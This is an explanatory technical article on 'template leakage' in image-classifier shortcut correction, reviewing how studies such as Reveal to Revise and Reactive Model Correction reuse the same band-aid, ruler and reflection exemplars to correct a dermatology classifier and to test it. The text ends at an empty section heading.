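# Template leakage: using the same artifact exemplars to correct and to test an image classifier

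## What are artifact exemplars, and how are they used to correct and test a classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from pictures people have labelled to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The labels give the right class but don't mark which part of the picture supports it. If an irrelevant object, such as a ruler, a band-aid or a timestamp, appears mostly in pictures with one label, the network can lower its training error by relying on that object. The object is called an artifact, and the network's reliance on it is called a shortcut. Researchers have developed several corrections, which are changes to a trained network intended to stop it from using the artifact. Many corrections need exemplars, which are images, or objects cut out of images, that show what the artifact looks like. Testing a correction usually requires exemplars too, and template leakage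 means using the same exemplars for both the correction and the test.

The ISIC 2019 dataset, a much-studied case from dermatology, holds 25,331 photographs of eight types of skin lesion, collected under the name of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Some types are malignant, such as melanoma, and others are benign, such as the melanocytic nevus, or common mole. Many photographs also show things irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists colourful band-aids near benign lesions, rulers and skin markings beside malignant ones, and reflections mainly in one benign class. The band-aids are the extreme case because they occur only in the nevus class.

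Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on this dataset and reached 82.15% accuracy on the tenth of the images they had held back for testing. This accuracy does not reveal the shortcut, because the held-back images come from the same collection, where every image with a band-aid shows a mole. The network may classify a future patient as healthy if there is a band-aid next to their melanoma.

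### From the discovery to a set of exemplars

Anders and colleagues treated the band-aid as a known problem. A developer who did not know about it could find it by looking for odd patterns in how the network reaches its answers, using steps that Pahde and colleagues describe in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. The developer first runs layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score for a class back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to their contribution. This gives each image a list of relevance scores. The developer then computes the distance between every pair of lists, plots the images as points on a plane, and looks for groups that sit apart from the rest. Every image in one such group contained a band-aid.

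When Pahde and colleagues clustered heatmaps of the input pixels for a melanoma classifier, the images with rulers were scattered across the plot, presumably because a ruler can lie anywhere in the frame. The same images formed a group when the researchers instead clustered relevance scores from inside the network. A person still has to inspect each group, since an outlying pattern may be a valid medical sign that the network seldom uses.

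The first exemplars come from the group, and the developer can use them to find more. Pahde and colleagues fit a provisional model of the artifact to the first few images, score every other image by its resemblance to that model, and have a person check the highest-scoring images. Refitting the model with the corrected labels improves it, and they repeat the cycle until the labels stop changing. Among images with no ruler label, the highest-scoring ones contained rulers that earlier annotators had missed. Researchers also reuse exemplars from other studies. Pahde and colleagues, for example, took their band-aid and ruler labels from Anders and colleagues.

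The same model of the artifact can locate the object in each picture. Tracing the resemblance score back to the pixels gives a heatmap, and a brightness threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. A developer can use the mask to cut out a band-aid and paste it into a photograph without one. A cut-out pasted repeatedly in this way is a template. The mask covers the pixels that contribute most to the score, which can differ from the area a person would outline. For a black circle imitating the view through a microscope, the networks responded to the rim, so the masks missed most of the circle.

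### The artifact direction

The "model of the artifact" in these steps is a vector called the artifact direction, also known as a concept activation vector (CAV). At a chosen layer with m neurons, the network turns an image x into m numbers, the layer activations a(x), and the remaining layers turn those numbers into class scores. The artifact direction lies in this m-dimensional space and points from the activations of images without the artifact to those of images with it. There are two usual ways to estimate it from exemplars.

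The older method is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to tell the two groups of activations apart, and to use its weight vector as the direction. But the weights that best separate two groups need not point from one group to the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to band-aids and also to skin tone, and the second responds to skin tone alone. The best band-aid detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the skin tone, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding a band-aid to a photograph changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). A correction that removed everything along (1, −1) would only shorten the band-aid's shift to about 70% of its original length.

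Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore proposed the pattern CAV, which asks how the activations vary with the label instead of how best to predict the label from them. With t = 1 for images that contain the artifact and t = 0 for the others, the estimate is

v ∝ cov(a, t) / var(t).

If a share p of the images contains the artifact, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the two group means, and the variance equals p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance therefore gives the mean activation of images with the artifact minus the mean activation of images without it.

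*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) compared the estimated directions with how activations changed when an artifact was inserted into images. On three datasets with VGG-16, the average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the covariance-based direction and below 0.6 with the directions from linear classifiers and other regressions. Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether an image contains the artifact, so *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde and colleagues) still used them to search for unlabelled exemplars.

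Whichever estimate a developer chooses, the vector's meaning depends on the exemplars, because the arithmetic cannot separate the artifact from whatever else they have in common. Anders and colleagues wanted a direction for the rounded corners on some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But every picture with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. The resulting direction seems to have captured both, and at a late layer the correction mainly reduced the relevance of the stole itself, which the network was supposed to recognise.

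### Four ways to correct the network

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, is the most direct use of the direction. Anders and colleagues insert a fixed step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where v is the artifact direction scaled to length one and z is the mean activation of clean images. The term vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an image lies from the clean average along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. If clean images average 2 along the direction and a band-aid pushes an image to 7, the image leaves the step at 2. So does every other image, with or without a band-aid, while everything at right angles to v stays as it was. The method needs no further training. It does assume that the network encodes all its useful information at right angles to v, which Anders and colleagues themselves call a strong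 assumption. Where it fails, the correction removes valid medical signs along with the artifact.

A-ClArC, the augmentative version, adds the artifact instead of removing it. It uses the same formula, but z is now the mean activation of images with the artifact, so the step makes an image's activations more like those of an image with a band-aid. The developer applies this at random to images of all classes while continuing to train the later layers. In one set of ImageNet experiments, Anders and colleagues did so with a probability of 50%, mixing the original and altered activations in equal parts. Once the band-aid signal appears as often with melanomas as with moles, it no longer helps to predict the label, and training should make the later layers insensitive to it. Dreyer and colleagues write both methods as one operation, a + γ(x)v, where γ(x) is the amount needed to bring the image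 to the clean average for P-ClArC and to the artifact average for A-ClArC.

Dreyer and colleagues thought this too indirect, since a network that trains on altered activations may unlearn the artifact only in part. Their own method, RR-ClArC (for Right Reason), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = (∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · v)².

Here f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and the gradient ∇ₐ f̃ is how much its output changes per small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by v gives the change for a small step along the artifact direction. Squaring the result penalises increases and decreases equally, and the penalty is zero when the output doesn't change along v. The developer freezes the chosen layer and all earlier ones, because otherwise training would change what v represents. The developer can also apply the penalty to a single class, so that a feature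 that leads to wrong predictions about moles can still be used for classes where it is legitimate.

This method takes its idea from an older one that works on pixels. In RRR, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced, the developer marks the irrelevant region of an image with a mask A, equal to 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, and adds to the loss

Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k )²,

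where x_d is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k. The network pays a price for being sensitive to anything inside the mask. Ross and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade matched the digit in training and was random in the test. A plain network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, against 96% in the test on digits without patches, and the penalty let them overcome the problem. RRR builds no direction and so escapes the difficulties of estimating one. In exchange it needs a mask for each image that it is to correct, and it has no answer to an artifact without edges, such as a change in brightness.

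All four methods require someone to have identified the artifact in at least some images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that authors usually assume such labels are available. In their own trials, labelling by hand was often infeasible, and automated clustering worked poorly when the artifact was complex or the groups were very unequal. This scarcity of exemplars is enough to give a developer a reason to use the same ones for both correction and testing.

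### What each test set can answer

Researchers can test a corrected network on three kinds of images. The first is a clean test set, which consists of held-out photographs without the artifact. Accuracy on this set shows whether the correction has harmed the network's ordinary performance, but it gives almost no information about the shortcut because the artifact is absent.

A pasted test set consists of clean test images with the artifact inserted. Many papers call it poisoned, biased or attacked. Researchers use it to test whether adding the artifact still changes the prediction. The comparison is strong because each image has an unaltered version that differs only in the inserted object. Pasting also produces combinations that the original data lack, such as a melanoma with a band-aid.

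The natural artifact subset consists of test photographs that already contained the artifact when they were taken. It shows how well the network classifies images with real artifacts, in the colours, positions and lighting found in clinics. These photographs have no artifact-free copies for comparison, and sometimes they all belong to one class. In ISIC 2019, every photograph in the natural band-aid subset shows a mole, so a network that called every picture with a band-aid a mole would score 100% on it. Accuracy on that subset cannot reveal the shortcut, and a successful correction might even lower it. Rulers occur in more than one class, so the natural ruler subset is a fairer test.

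For the band-aids, Anders and colleagues inserted the artifact by adding its direction to the activations, leaving the pixels unchanged. At one middle layer, this cut the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30 and raised that of the nevus class from 0.51 to 0.94. With P-ClArC, the two averages returned to 0.96 and 0.52, but the test had added the same vector that the correction removes. Discussing the same procedure on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues call such a result "not sufficient" for that reason, so they also examined heatmaps of three real photographs of moles with band-aids. Three photographs are limited evidence, but they revealed a fault that the probabilities had not. At the middle layer, where the probabilities had almost fully recovered, the heatmaps were diffuse. The direction partly represented the mole, and the correction often reduced the relevance of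 the mole as well as the band-aid. The heatmaps were much cleaner at a later layer.

### Data leakage, and the special form it takes here

Template leakage is a form of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not hold in the population the researchers want to describe, so the measured performance is usually too high. The simplest example is testing a model on its own training data. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One entry concerns dermatology,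 where duplicate images appeared in both the training and test sets.

A developer correcting the band-aid shortcut can keep her training and test photographs separate and still leak the artifact between them. Suppose she fits the artifact direction on the training photographs, then cuts a band-aid out of one of them and pastes it into the held-out photographs. A search for duplicate photographs would find nothing, but the same band-aid is used for both fitting and testing. This is a same-template test, and it can make the correction look more successful than it is, while the accuracy measured on clean images may still be reliable.

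"Template leakage" is a descriptive name for this arrangement, not an established term. It is not one of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, and their survey excludes research into new methods, which includes most work on corrections. Their closest type is nonindependence between training and test samples. Their example is a study of tissue images in which the model was tested on patients who had also supplied training images, although the claim was about new patients. In the developer's case, the same band-aid, rather than the same patient, is used in both correction and testing.

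Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between the two sets as leakage if the claim concerns data with the same dependence, and this exception matters here too. If a watermark looks identical in every picture that bears it, a developer who only wants the network to ignore that watermark can reasonably test with it. Band-aids vary in colour and shape, and rulers vary by make, so a claim that the network now ignores band-aids or rulers needs a test with ones that were not used in the correction.

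## Where do published correction studies reuse their exemplars?

The developer in that example is invented, but published studies follow much the same steps. Most of the studies discussed here come from researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, who also developed the ClArC methods. They describe their procedures in enough detail to trace a band-aid most of the way from its original photograph to the test images. But they usually don't say how they divided the band-aids between correction and test, even where they explain how they divided the photographs.

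### One set of masks for the correction and the test

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combined finding a shortcut, correcting it and running the final test in a single cycle. To save the labour of drawing outlines by hand, they automatically generated the masks that RRR needs and used them in every later step.

For band-aids, the researchers first fit an artifact direction on the labelled photographs with a linear classifier and use the resulting heatmaps to make a mask for each photograph. These masks guide the RRR correction. For the test, they use the same masking method to crop band-aids from "random artifactual samples" and paste them into test images. They also measure artifact relevance, the share of the network's relevance that falls on the band-aid, again using a mask to define where the band-aid is.

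Their version of RRR differs a little from the original. The penalty is

L = |∇ₓ f(x)ₚ| · M / (‖∇ₓ f(x)ₚ‖ ‖M‖),

where f(x)ₚ is the score of the predicted class and M is the mask. This is the cosine of the angle between the mask and the absolute gradient. It is zero when no pixel inside the mask affects the score, and it does not depend on the overall size of the gradient, which varies a lot between images. They also tried CDEP, which penalises the same masked region but calculates its importance during the forward pass instead of from gradients. In each case they retrained only the last dense layers, for ten epochs.

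The results for VGG-16 and band-aids were as follows, in per cent.

| Correction | Artifact relevance | Accuracy on pasted images | Accuracy on the original test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| RRR | 14.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CDEP | 23.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| P-ClArC | 41.9 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| A-ClArC | 42.8 | 73.1 | 78.4 |

RRR cut the artifact relevance by more than two thirds but raised accuracy on the pasted images by only 2.9 percentage points, or about 73 more correct answers on a test set of about 2,500 photographs. The accuracy gap between original and pasted images narrowed from 8.6 points to 3.6, but 2.1 points of that 5-point reduction came from lower accuracy on the original images. Even a perfect correction might leave some gap, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion, as Pahde and colleagues point out.

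RRR and CDEP, the two methods that reduced artifact relevance the most, are also the two that use masks during training. Part of their lead therefore reflects how the researchers measured success, because they trained the network to be less sensitive inside the masks and then measured relevance inside masks from the same source. RRR uses gradients and the test uses layer-wise relevance propagation, but both depend on the same estimate of where the band-aid is.

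### Did the pasted band-aids come from training photographs?

Pahde and colleagues state that they used the training images (80% of the dataset) to train the network and to detect and unlearn the shortcut. They used another 10% to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty, and the last 10% for evaluation. So they pasted the band-aids onto photographs they had not used in the correction, but they do not say which of the three parts the band-aids came from.

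The pseudocode by Pahde and colleagues computes the masks from labelled images in the training data and uses the same masks for both the correction and the evaluation. Read literally, it implies that the pasted band-aids came from the training photographs. But it also uses the training data for the evaluation, while the published scores are for test images, so it is probably too schematic to establish where the band-aids came from. The instructions published with the code don't establish this either. They supply a ready-made list of the images with artifacts and a set of heatmaps, saved in one folder, and don't mention a division into training and test artifacts.

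If the band-aids came from training photographs, the test reused the band-aids on which the researchers had fitted the correction. If they came from test photographs, the band-aids were new, but their outlines still came from a direction fitted on the training band-aids. The researchers also chose the penalty strength by "validation performance" and do not say whether the validation images included pasted band-aids. If so, the band-aids could have influenced that choice too.

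Pahde and colleagues note that the masks, once generated, can be reused for every model under study, and their paper covers VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. RRR reduced the artifact relevance in all three, which is good evidence that it does not depend on one architecture. The results are weaker evidence that RRR works for band-aids in general, because all three may rest on the same band-aids with the same outlines.

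One experiment in the paper comes closer to an independent test. The researchers corrected VGG-16 for skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers, and measured all three artifacts after each step. Correcting for skin markings lowered the relevance of band-aids from 45.5% to 35.0% and raised accuracy on images with pasted band-aids from 71.5% to 72.6%, before the researchers had used any band-aid exemplars for correction. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network represents the two artifacts with overlapping features. The band-aid correction then lowered the relevance to 16.8% and raised the accuracy to 74.6%. Over a third of the total fall in relevance came from exemplars of a different artifact, although the same method produced the masks for both artifacts.

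A correction can fail even when it is tested on the same template. In another experiment, the researchers wrote the words "Clever Hans" across 10% of the melanoma images, varying the size, position and rotation, and then across every test image. VGG-16 scored 86.9% on the original test images and 19.1% on the altered ones. RRR raised the score on the altered images to only 32.4%, and no other method exceeded 21.0%. The researchers concluded that the signal was too strong to overcome by retraining the last layers. A test that reuses the correction's template can show that the correction fails, but not that it works on other templates.

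### Pasted artifacts that also define the direction

*Reveal to Revise* took the artifact direction from photographs of real band-aids, but *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) used pasted artifacts for the direction as well. Its method, R-ClArC, is meant to limit the damage that P-ClArC does to images without an artifact. It applies the projection only when a condition holds, such as the network predicting a class associated with the artifact, or a separate detector finding the artifact in the image.

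For ISIC 2019, they located band-aids, skin markings and reflections with the *Reveal to Revise* method and discarded, by eye, the heatmaps that highlighted the wrong area. They then blended each artifact into a clean photograph according to

new image = h · (artifact image) + (1 − h) · (clean image),

where h is the heatmap value at each pixel. Where h is 1, the artifact replaces the clean photograph, and where h is 0.4, the result is 40% artifact image and 60% clean image. For each artifact, the researchers took 1,000 clean photographs from the classes in which it occurs and made a second version of each with the artifact blended in. The artifact direction is the pattern CAV of the two sets.

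Because this design uses two versions of the same photographs, everything outside the blended area cancels out, which keeps other differences between the exemplars, such as skin tone, out of the direction. Bareeva and colleagues found that these directions matched the effect of pasting an artifact better than directions from natural photographs usually did. But the direction also includes whatever the pasting itself adds, such as a soft edge or a change in brightness around the reflection.

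The test set consists of test photographs with reflections from the same collection of heatmaps, blended in by the same formula. Bareeva and colleagues describe both uses together and do not mention reserving any reflections for the test. They also do not make clear whether the 1,000 photographs used to find the direction were separate from the test photographs. For the detector, which they trained on natural artifacts, they did hold out a fifth of the images. Its accuracy on those images was between 91.8% and 100%, depending on the artifact and the network.

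VGG-16 classified only 20.1% of the images with pasted reflections correctly. Applying P-ClArC to every image raised this to 56.8%, but the version that required a detector to find an artifact first reached only 27.6%. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the detector sometimes failed to trigger the correction, although it was 93.4% accurate for reflections in held-out photographs. One likely reason it did worse on pasted reflections is that the researchers had trained it on natural ones, which produced different activations. P-ClArC didn't have this disadvantage because its direction came from pasted reflections. P-ClArC also removed the directions of all three artifacts, while the detector version removed only those it found, which may explain part of the difference.

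On ResNet-18, by contrast, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on the pasted images from 50.1% to 45.1%, even though the correction and the test shared cut-outs and a blending method. The version that depended on the predicted class did better, at 59.5%.

### Tests with one inserted mark

A test can also use artificial artifacts. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues used real band-aids and rulers to study how well a direction finds and locates artifacts, but they measured how well corrections worked on artifacts they had inserted themselves. They put the black microscope circle on 20% of the melanoma images and a timestamp on 10% of the images of diseased digestive tracts. They also brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. For the test, they applied the same alteration to images of every class.

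The researchers inserted the circle and the timestamp, so they knew exactly which pixels had changed and could use true masks for both RRR and the artifact relevance. Errors in the automatic outlines therefore could not affect these results. Training and testing still used the same kind of artifact. ResNet-50 scored 87% on clean skin images and 28% when each had the black circle. With the reactive form of P-ClArC, it scored 60% on the images with circles, which supports a claim about the inserted circle. While clustering the melanoma images, the researchers also found a group with a different type of black circle, which could have provided a second style for the test.

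Pahde and colleagues did use unseen photographs to test how well a direction finds real artifacts. They fitted directions for band-aids and rulers, then ranked test photographs by their resemblance to each direction. For both artifacts, the probability that a photograph with the artifact ranked above one without it was 0.99 or higher at nearly every layer they tried in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A direction can therefore recognise rulers in new photographs, but it can do so without capturing everything about the ruler that affects the diagnosis, which a correction requires.

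The overlap is closest in the band-aid test by Anders and colleagues, who added the artifact direction itself to the activations instead of pasting an object.

A more recent study, *Stable but Wrong* (2026), uses a single fixed patch as the artifact. On held-out photographs, sensitivity to the shortcut falls from 0.335 to about 0.101, a reduction of about 70%. Holding out photographs does not provide a new patch, though. If the images used for the correction contained the same patch, the 70% applies to that patch and could differ for a patch of another colour or shape.

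### Why three scores can improve together

Researchers seldom rely on accuracy alone. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues corrected networks with RR-ClArC and reported accuracy on pasted images, artifact relevance, and a score based on the artifact direction. For real artifacts such as band-aids, these measures have a common source, so improvement in all three is not independent confirmation. The researchers used automatic masks to cut artifacts from "known artifact samples" and paste them into test images, but did not say which split the samples came from. They used masks of the same kind to define the region for artifact relevance.

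The third score, TCAV, is the share of images with the artifact for which a small step along the artifact direction raises the network's output. A share of one half indicates no consistent effect, so the researchers report ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|, where lower is better. To avoid scoring a correction with its own estimated direction, they compute a separate "ground truth" direction for each image:

h = a(x_pasted) − a(x).

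This is the change in the activations after someone pastes a band-aid into image x. It is a ground truth for the effect of pasting, and it can differ from the effect of a real band-aid on the skin. It is also closely related to the accuracy test. TCAV uses the sign of ∇f̃ · h, and for a small change,

∇f̃ · h ≈ f̃(a(x_pasted)) − f̃(a(x)),

where f̃ is again the part of the network after the chosen layer. The right-hand side is the change in output caused by pasting, which is also what lowers accuracy on pasted images. The direction-based score is thus an approximate second measurement of the same event. It can still add information, because it may register a change too small to alter the predicted class.

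An error in the mask can make all three measures improve while the network still relies on the artifact. Suppose that a band-aid has a bright pad and a pale strip, and that the mask covers only the pad. Before the correction, 45% of the relevance lies on the pad, 20% on the strip and 35% on the lesion. Afterwards the shares are 10%, 45% and 45%. The reported artifact relevance falls from 45% to 10%, although the relevance on the whole band-aid falls only from 65% to 55%. Accuracy on the pasted images improves because they contain only pads. ΔTCAV can fall too, because its "ground truth" direction also comes from pasted pads. Pahde and colleagues call the automated evaluation with estimated masks error-prone.

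The measures sometimes disagree, so they are not redundant. For VGG-16 and band-aids, correction with the pattern CAV reduced artifact relevance from 51% to 31% and raised accuracy on pasted images from 75% to 79%. For EfficientNet-B0, the same method appeared to reduce reliance on the band-aid, with artifact relevance falling from 37% to 34% and ΔTCAV from 0.20 to 0.14, but accuracy also fell, from 82% to 79% on pasted images and from 87% to 84% on clean ones. In *Reveal to Revise*, A-ClArC somewhat improved accuracy on pasted band-aids but left artifact relevance almost unchanged. Pahde and colleagues suspected that A-ClArC encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching its answer but does not directly penalise its use of the artifact.

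Such disagreements are useful warnings. Agreement among the three scores is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations, because a single bad set of cut-outs could have produced it.

### What a correction and its test can share

The list below ranks the kinds of overlap between a correction and its test from closest to loosest. A test that shares one item with the correction usually shares most of the later ones too.

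1. Identical pixels. The developer fits the correction on a band-aid and pastes the same cut-out into the test images. Success may mean only that the network now ignores this band-aid. Rotating or resizing the cut-out makes the test somewhat harder, but the colours and printed details stay the same.

2. The source photograph. A developer might crop one end of a ruler for the correction and the other end for the test. No pixel is the same, but the camera, the lighting and the ruler are. A search for duplicate cut-outs would miss the connection, so the developer has to record which photograph each one came from.

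3. The artifact's style. The cut-outs come from different photographs but show the same make of ruler or the same colour of band-aid. This matters in practice. Bissoto, in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, reports that models trained to resist artifacts improved only on test sets whose artifacts resembled those in the training data. The result suggests that the models had learned to ignore a known set of artifacts.

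4. The pasting procedure. Even a new make of ruler may have the same soft edge or unnatural brightness if the developer blends it in by the same method. The risk is greatest when pasted images also supply the direction, as they do for Bareeva and colleagues, because the correction can then remove traces of the pasting. It is smaller in *Reveal to Revise*, where the direction came from natural photographs and pasting began only with the test.

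5. The masking tool. If one tool outlines the artifacts for both correction and test, the parts that it misses are missing from both. New photographs do not solve this problem, since the tool may make the same mistake on them. Masks drawn by a person, or artifacts inserted at a known position, do.

6. The tool that selected the images. In a set of hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues found that a network estimated children's ages partly from the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand. Resizing the X-rays to show every hand at a similar size had made the marker look larger for younger children. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the images in which individual neurons contributed most to the prediction, whereas clustering the relevance scores did not reveal it. A developer who had used only the clustering would have had no "L" exemplars for either the correction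 or the test. The same can happen with one unusual style of a known artifact. If the tool misses it, photographs with that style may end up among the supposedly clean images, where they distort both the artifact direction and the baseline for the test.

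## Why does a correction pass a test built from its own exemplars?

When a correction and its test share exemplars, the correction starts with an advantage, and for P-ClArC a few lines of algebra show how large it can be. Suppose that pasting a particular ruler into a photograph always shifts the activations at the chosen layer by the same vector d. A clean photograph with activations a then has activations a + d once the ruler is in it. P-ClArC replaces a with h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z), where v is the artifact direction at length one and z is the clean average. Putting a + d into the formula gives

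h(a + d) = h(a) + (d − v vᵀd).

The bracket holds the part of d at right angles to v. If v is parallel to d, there is no such part, and

h(a + d) = h(a).

The later layers receive the same numbers for the clean photograph and the pasted one, so they give the same prediction. This result doesn't depend on how the network responds to any other ruler.

If a developer fits v to the same photographs with and without a pasted ruler, v will be parallel to d. Each pair of photographs differs by d, so the means of the two groups also differ by d, and the pattern CAV is the difference between those means. Pasting the ruler into new photographs adds d again, and the correction removes it.

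Equal predictions can still be wrong. Bareeva and colleagues also tried P-ClArC on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-rendered birds. They put a green box into a third of the training pictures of one species and labelled those pictures as the other species. P-ClArC raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%. The corrected network often mistook the second species for the first. A test on the box pictures alone would have missed this error because the box appeared only with the first species.

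### Two rulers on three axes

A small example shows how a correction affects a ruler that the developer did not use. The layer in this example has three perpendicular axes. The first represents what all rulers share, such as evenly spaced marks. The second represents the template's own look, perhaps black print on white plastic, and the third the look of another make, perhaps etched steel. The template shifts the activations by (1, 2, 0), and the steel ruler shifts them by (1, 0, 2). The network's output, such as its melanoma score, is the sum of the three activations weighted by (1, 0.5, 0.5). Before any correction, each ruler raises the score by 2.

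The developer fits the direction on the template, so v = (1, 2, 0)/√5. P-ClArC then removes the template's shift completely. The steel ruler's shift has a component of only 1/√5 along v, so the correction subtracts (0.2, 0.4, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.4, 2). The effect on the score is now

0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6.

The share of effect removed is the reduction in the artifact's effect divided by its effect before the correction. It is 100% for the template and 20% for the steel ruler.

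RR-ClArC changes the network's weights instead of its activations, but in a linear example it gives the same numbers. The gradient of a weighted sum is simply the weights w, so the penalty (w · v)² is zero when w has no component along v. The smallest change that achieves this is to subtract that component:

(1, 0.5, 0.5) − (0.4, 0.8, 0) = (0.6, −0.3, 0.5).

With the new weights, the template moves the score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the steel ruler moves it by 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. The results agree because removing v from the shift gives the same product as removing it from the weights.

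With the new weights, the template has no effect because a negative weight on its own look cancels the positive weight, 0.6, that the network still gives to what all rulers share. Real training could produce different weights, because the ordinary loss also affects them. If steel rulers appear mostly beside melanomas in the training photographs, that loss does not push the network to lower the 0.5 weight on their look.

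A direction that points only along the shared axis, v = (1, 0, 0), removes 50% of the effect of either ruler. The direction fitted on the template removes 100% of the template's effect but only 20% of the steel ruler's. A same-template test can therefore rank two corrections in the wrong order, as well as exaggerate a correction's success.

### What more styles can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy is to fit the direction on several makes of ruler. Suppose that every make shifts the shared axis by 1 and an axis of its own by 2, and that the developer averages the shifts of n makes. The shared part stays at 1, while each look shrinks to 2/n because it occurs in only one of the n shifts. The cosine between this average and the shift of an unseen make is

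1 / (√5 · √(1 + 4/n)).

The cosine between the average direction of the known makes and the unseen ruler's shift is 0.20 for one known make and 0.32 for four. It can never exceed 1/√5, or about 0.45, because the known makes contain no information about a look that none of them has. As the number of known makes grows, their average direction approaches the shared axis, which accounts for a length of 1 in the unseen ruler's shift, whose total length is √5.

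However, a low cosine does not necessarily mean a small effect on predictions. If the network gives every look the same output weight of 0.5, the correction removes a share n/(n + 4) of an unseen make's effect.

| Makes used for fitting | Cosine with an unseen make | Effect removed, makes used | Effect removed, unseen make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.40 | 100% | 80% |
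| Very many | 0.45 | 100% | nearly 100% |

The unseen look stays in the activations even in the last row. The average direction contains a little of every known look, and subtracting all those small amounts lowers the score by as much as the unseen look raises it. This works only if the network relies on the new look about as much as on the old ones. If the new look had an output weight of 1, the share removed would level off at 67%. In either case, the correction scores 100% in every row on the makes used in fitting, so that result doesn't indicate how well it will work on a new ruler.

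A developer might prefer to remove each make's direction separately instead of averaging them. P-ClArC has a version for this, in which the columns of a matrix V are the directions:

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z).

In the ruler example, removing the whole space of known shifts works no better on an unseen make than removing only their average. The part of the unseen make's shift that lies in that space points exactly along the average, so both corrections remove the same amount of it.

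Removing many directions can also greatly reduce accuracy. In another FunnyBirds experiment, Bareeva and colleagues placed up to ten kinds of background object in half of the pictures of one species out of ten, then removed all ten directions. The accuracy of VGG-16 on clean pictures fell from 91.8% to 4.6%, which is worse than guessing. The directions overlapped with the features that distinguish the species. Ten makes of ruler are more alike than these ten kinds of object, so removing their directions could well reduce accuracy less.

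### How far real networks follow the algebra

The derivation assumes that the template causes the same shift in every photograph, which is only roughly true in real networks. Dreyer and colleagues found that an artifact direction matched the average shift better than it matched the shifts of individual images. In some images the artifact hardly changed the activations, for instance when they put a black timestamp on a dark background or brightened an X-ray that was already bright.

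A shift can keep much of its length after correction even when its cosine with v is high. If the cosine is c, P-ClArC leaves √(1 − c²) of the length, which is 44% at a cosine of 0.9.

This helps to explain why Bareeva and colleagues got mixed results with pasted reflections. In VGG-16, where P-ClArC raised accuracy on the pasted images, their direction for reflections had an average cosine of 0.919 with the measured shifts. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, where accuracy fell, the average cosines were 0.617 and 0.655. The pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only three networks, and the correction also removed the directions of two other artifacts.

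The green box fits this explanation less well. Its cosine in EfficientNet-B0 was 0.859, yet accuracy on the pictures with the box fell from 6.1% to 3.0% after P-ClArC. At that cosine, about half the length of the shift remains, and the later layers may respond strongly to that half.

RR-ClArC has a further gap between the algebra and practice, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. For example, a neuron might output zero until its input exceeds 1, and then increase by the same amount as the input. At an input of 0, its gradient and the penalty are both zero, but shifting the input by 2 raises the output by 1.

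Dreyer and colleagues' results show how much this kind of difference can matter. They hid a barely visible text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of some melanoma photographs, and VGG-16 learned to rely on it. RR-ClArC then cut the network's average sensitivity along the artifact direction by 97%, from 3.68 to 0.12. A fall was to be expected, because the correction penalises sensitivity along that same direction. The researchers also inserted the message into test photographs and found that the correction reduced the accuracy gap between clean and altered images from 41.3 points to 17.3. About two fifths of the gap remained, even though the test used the same kind of artifact as the correction.

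Using the same template to correct and test a classifier makes a good score much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The advantage is largest when the template shifts all images in nearly the same way, and smaller when the shift depends on the background.

### Tuning on pasted images

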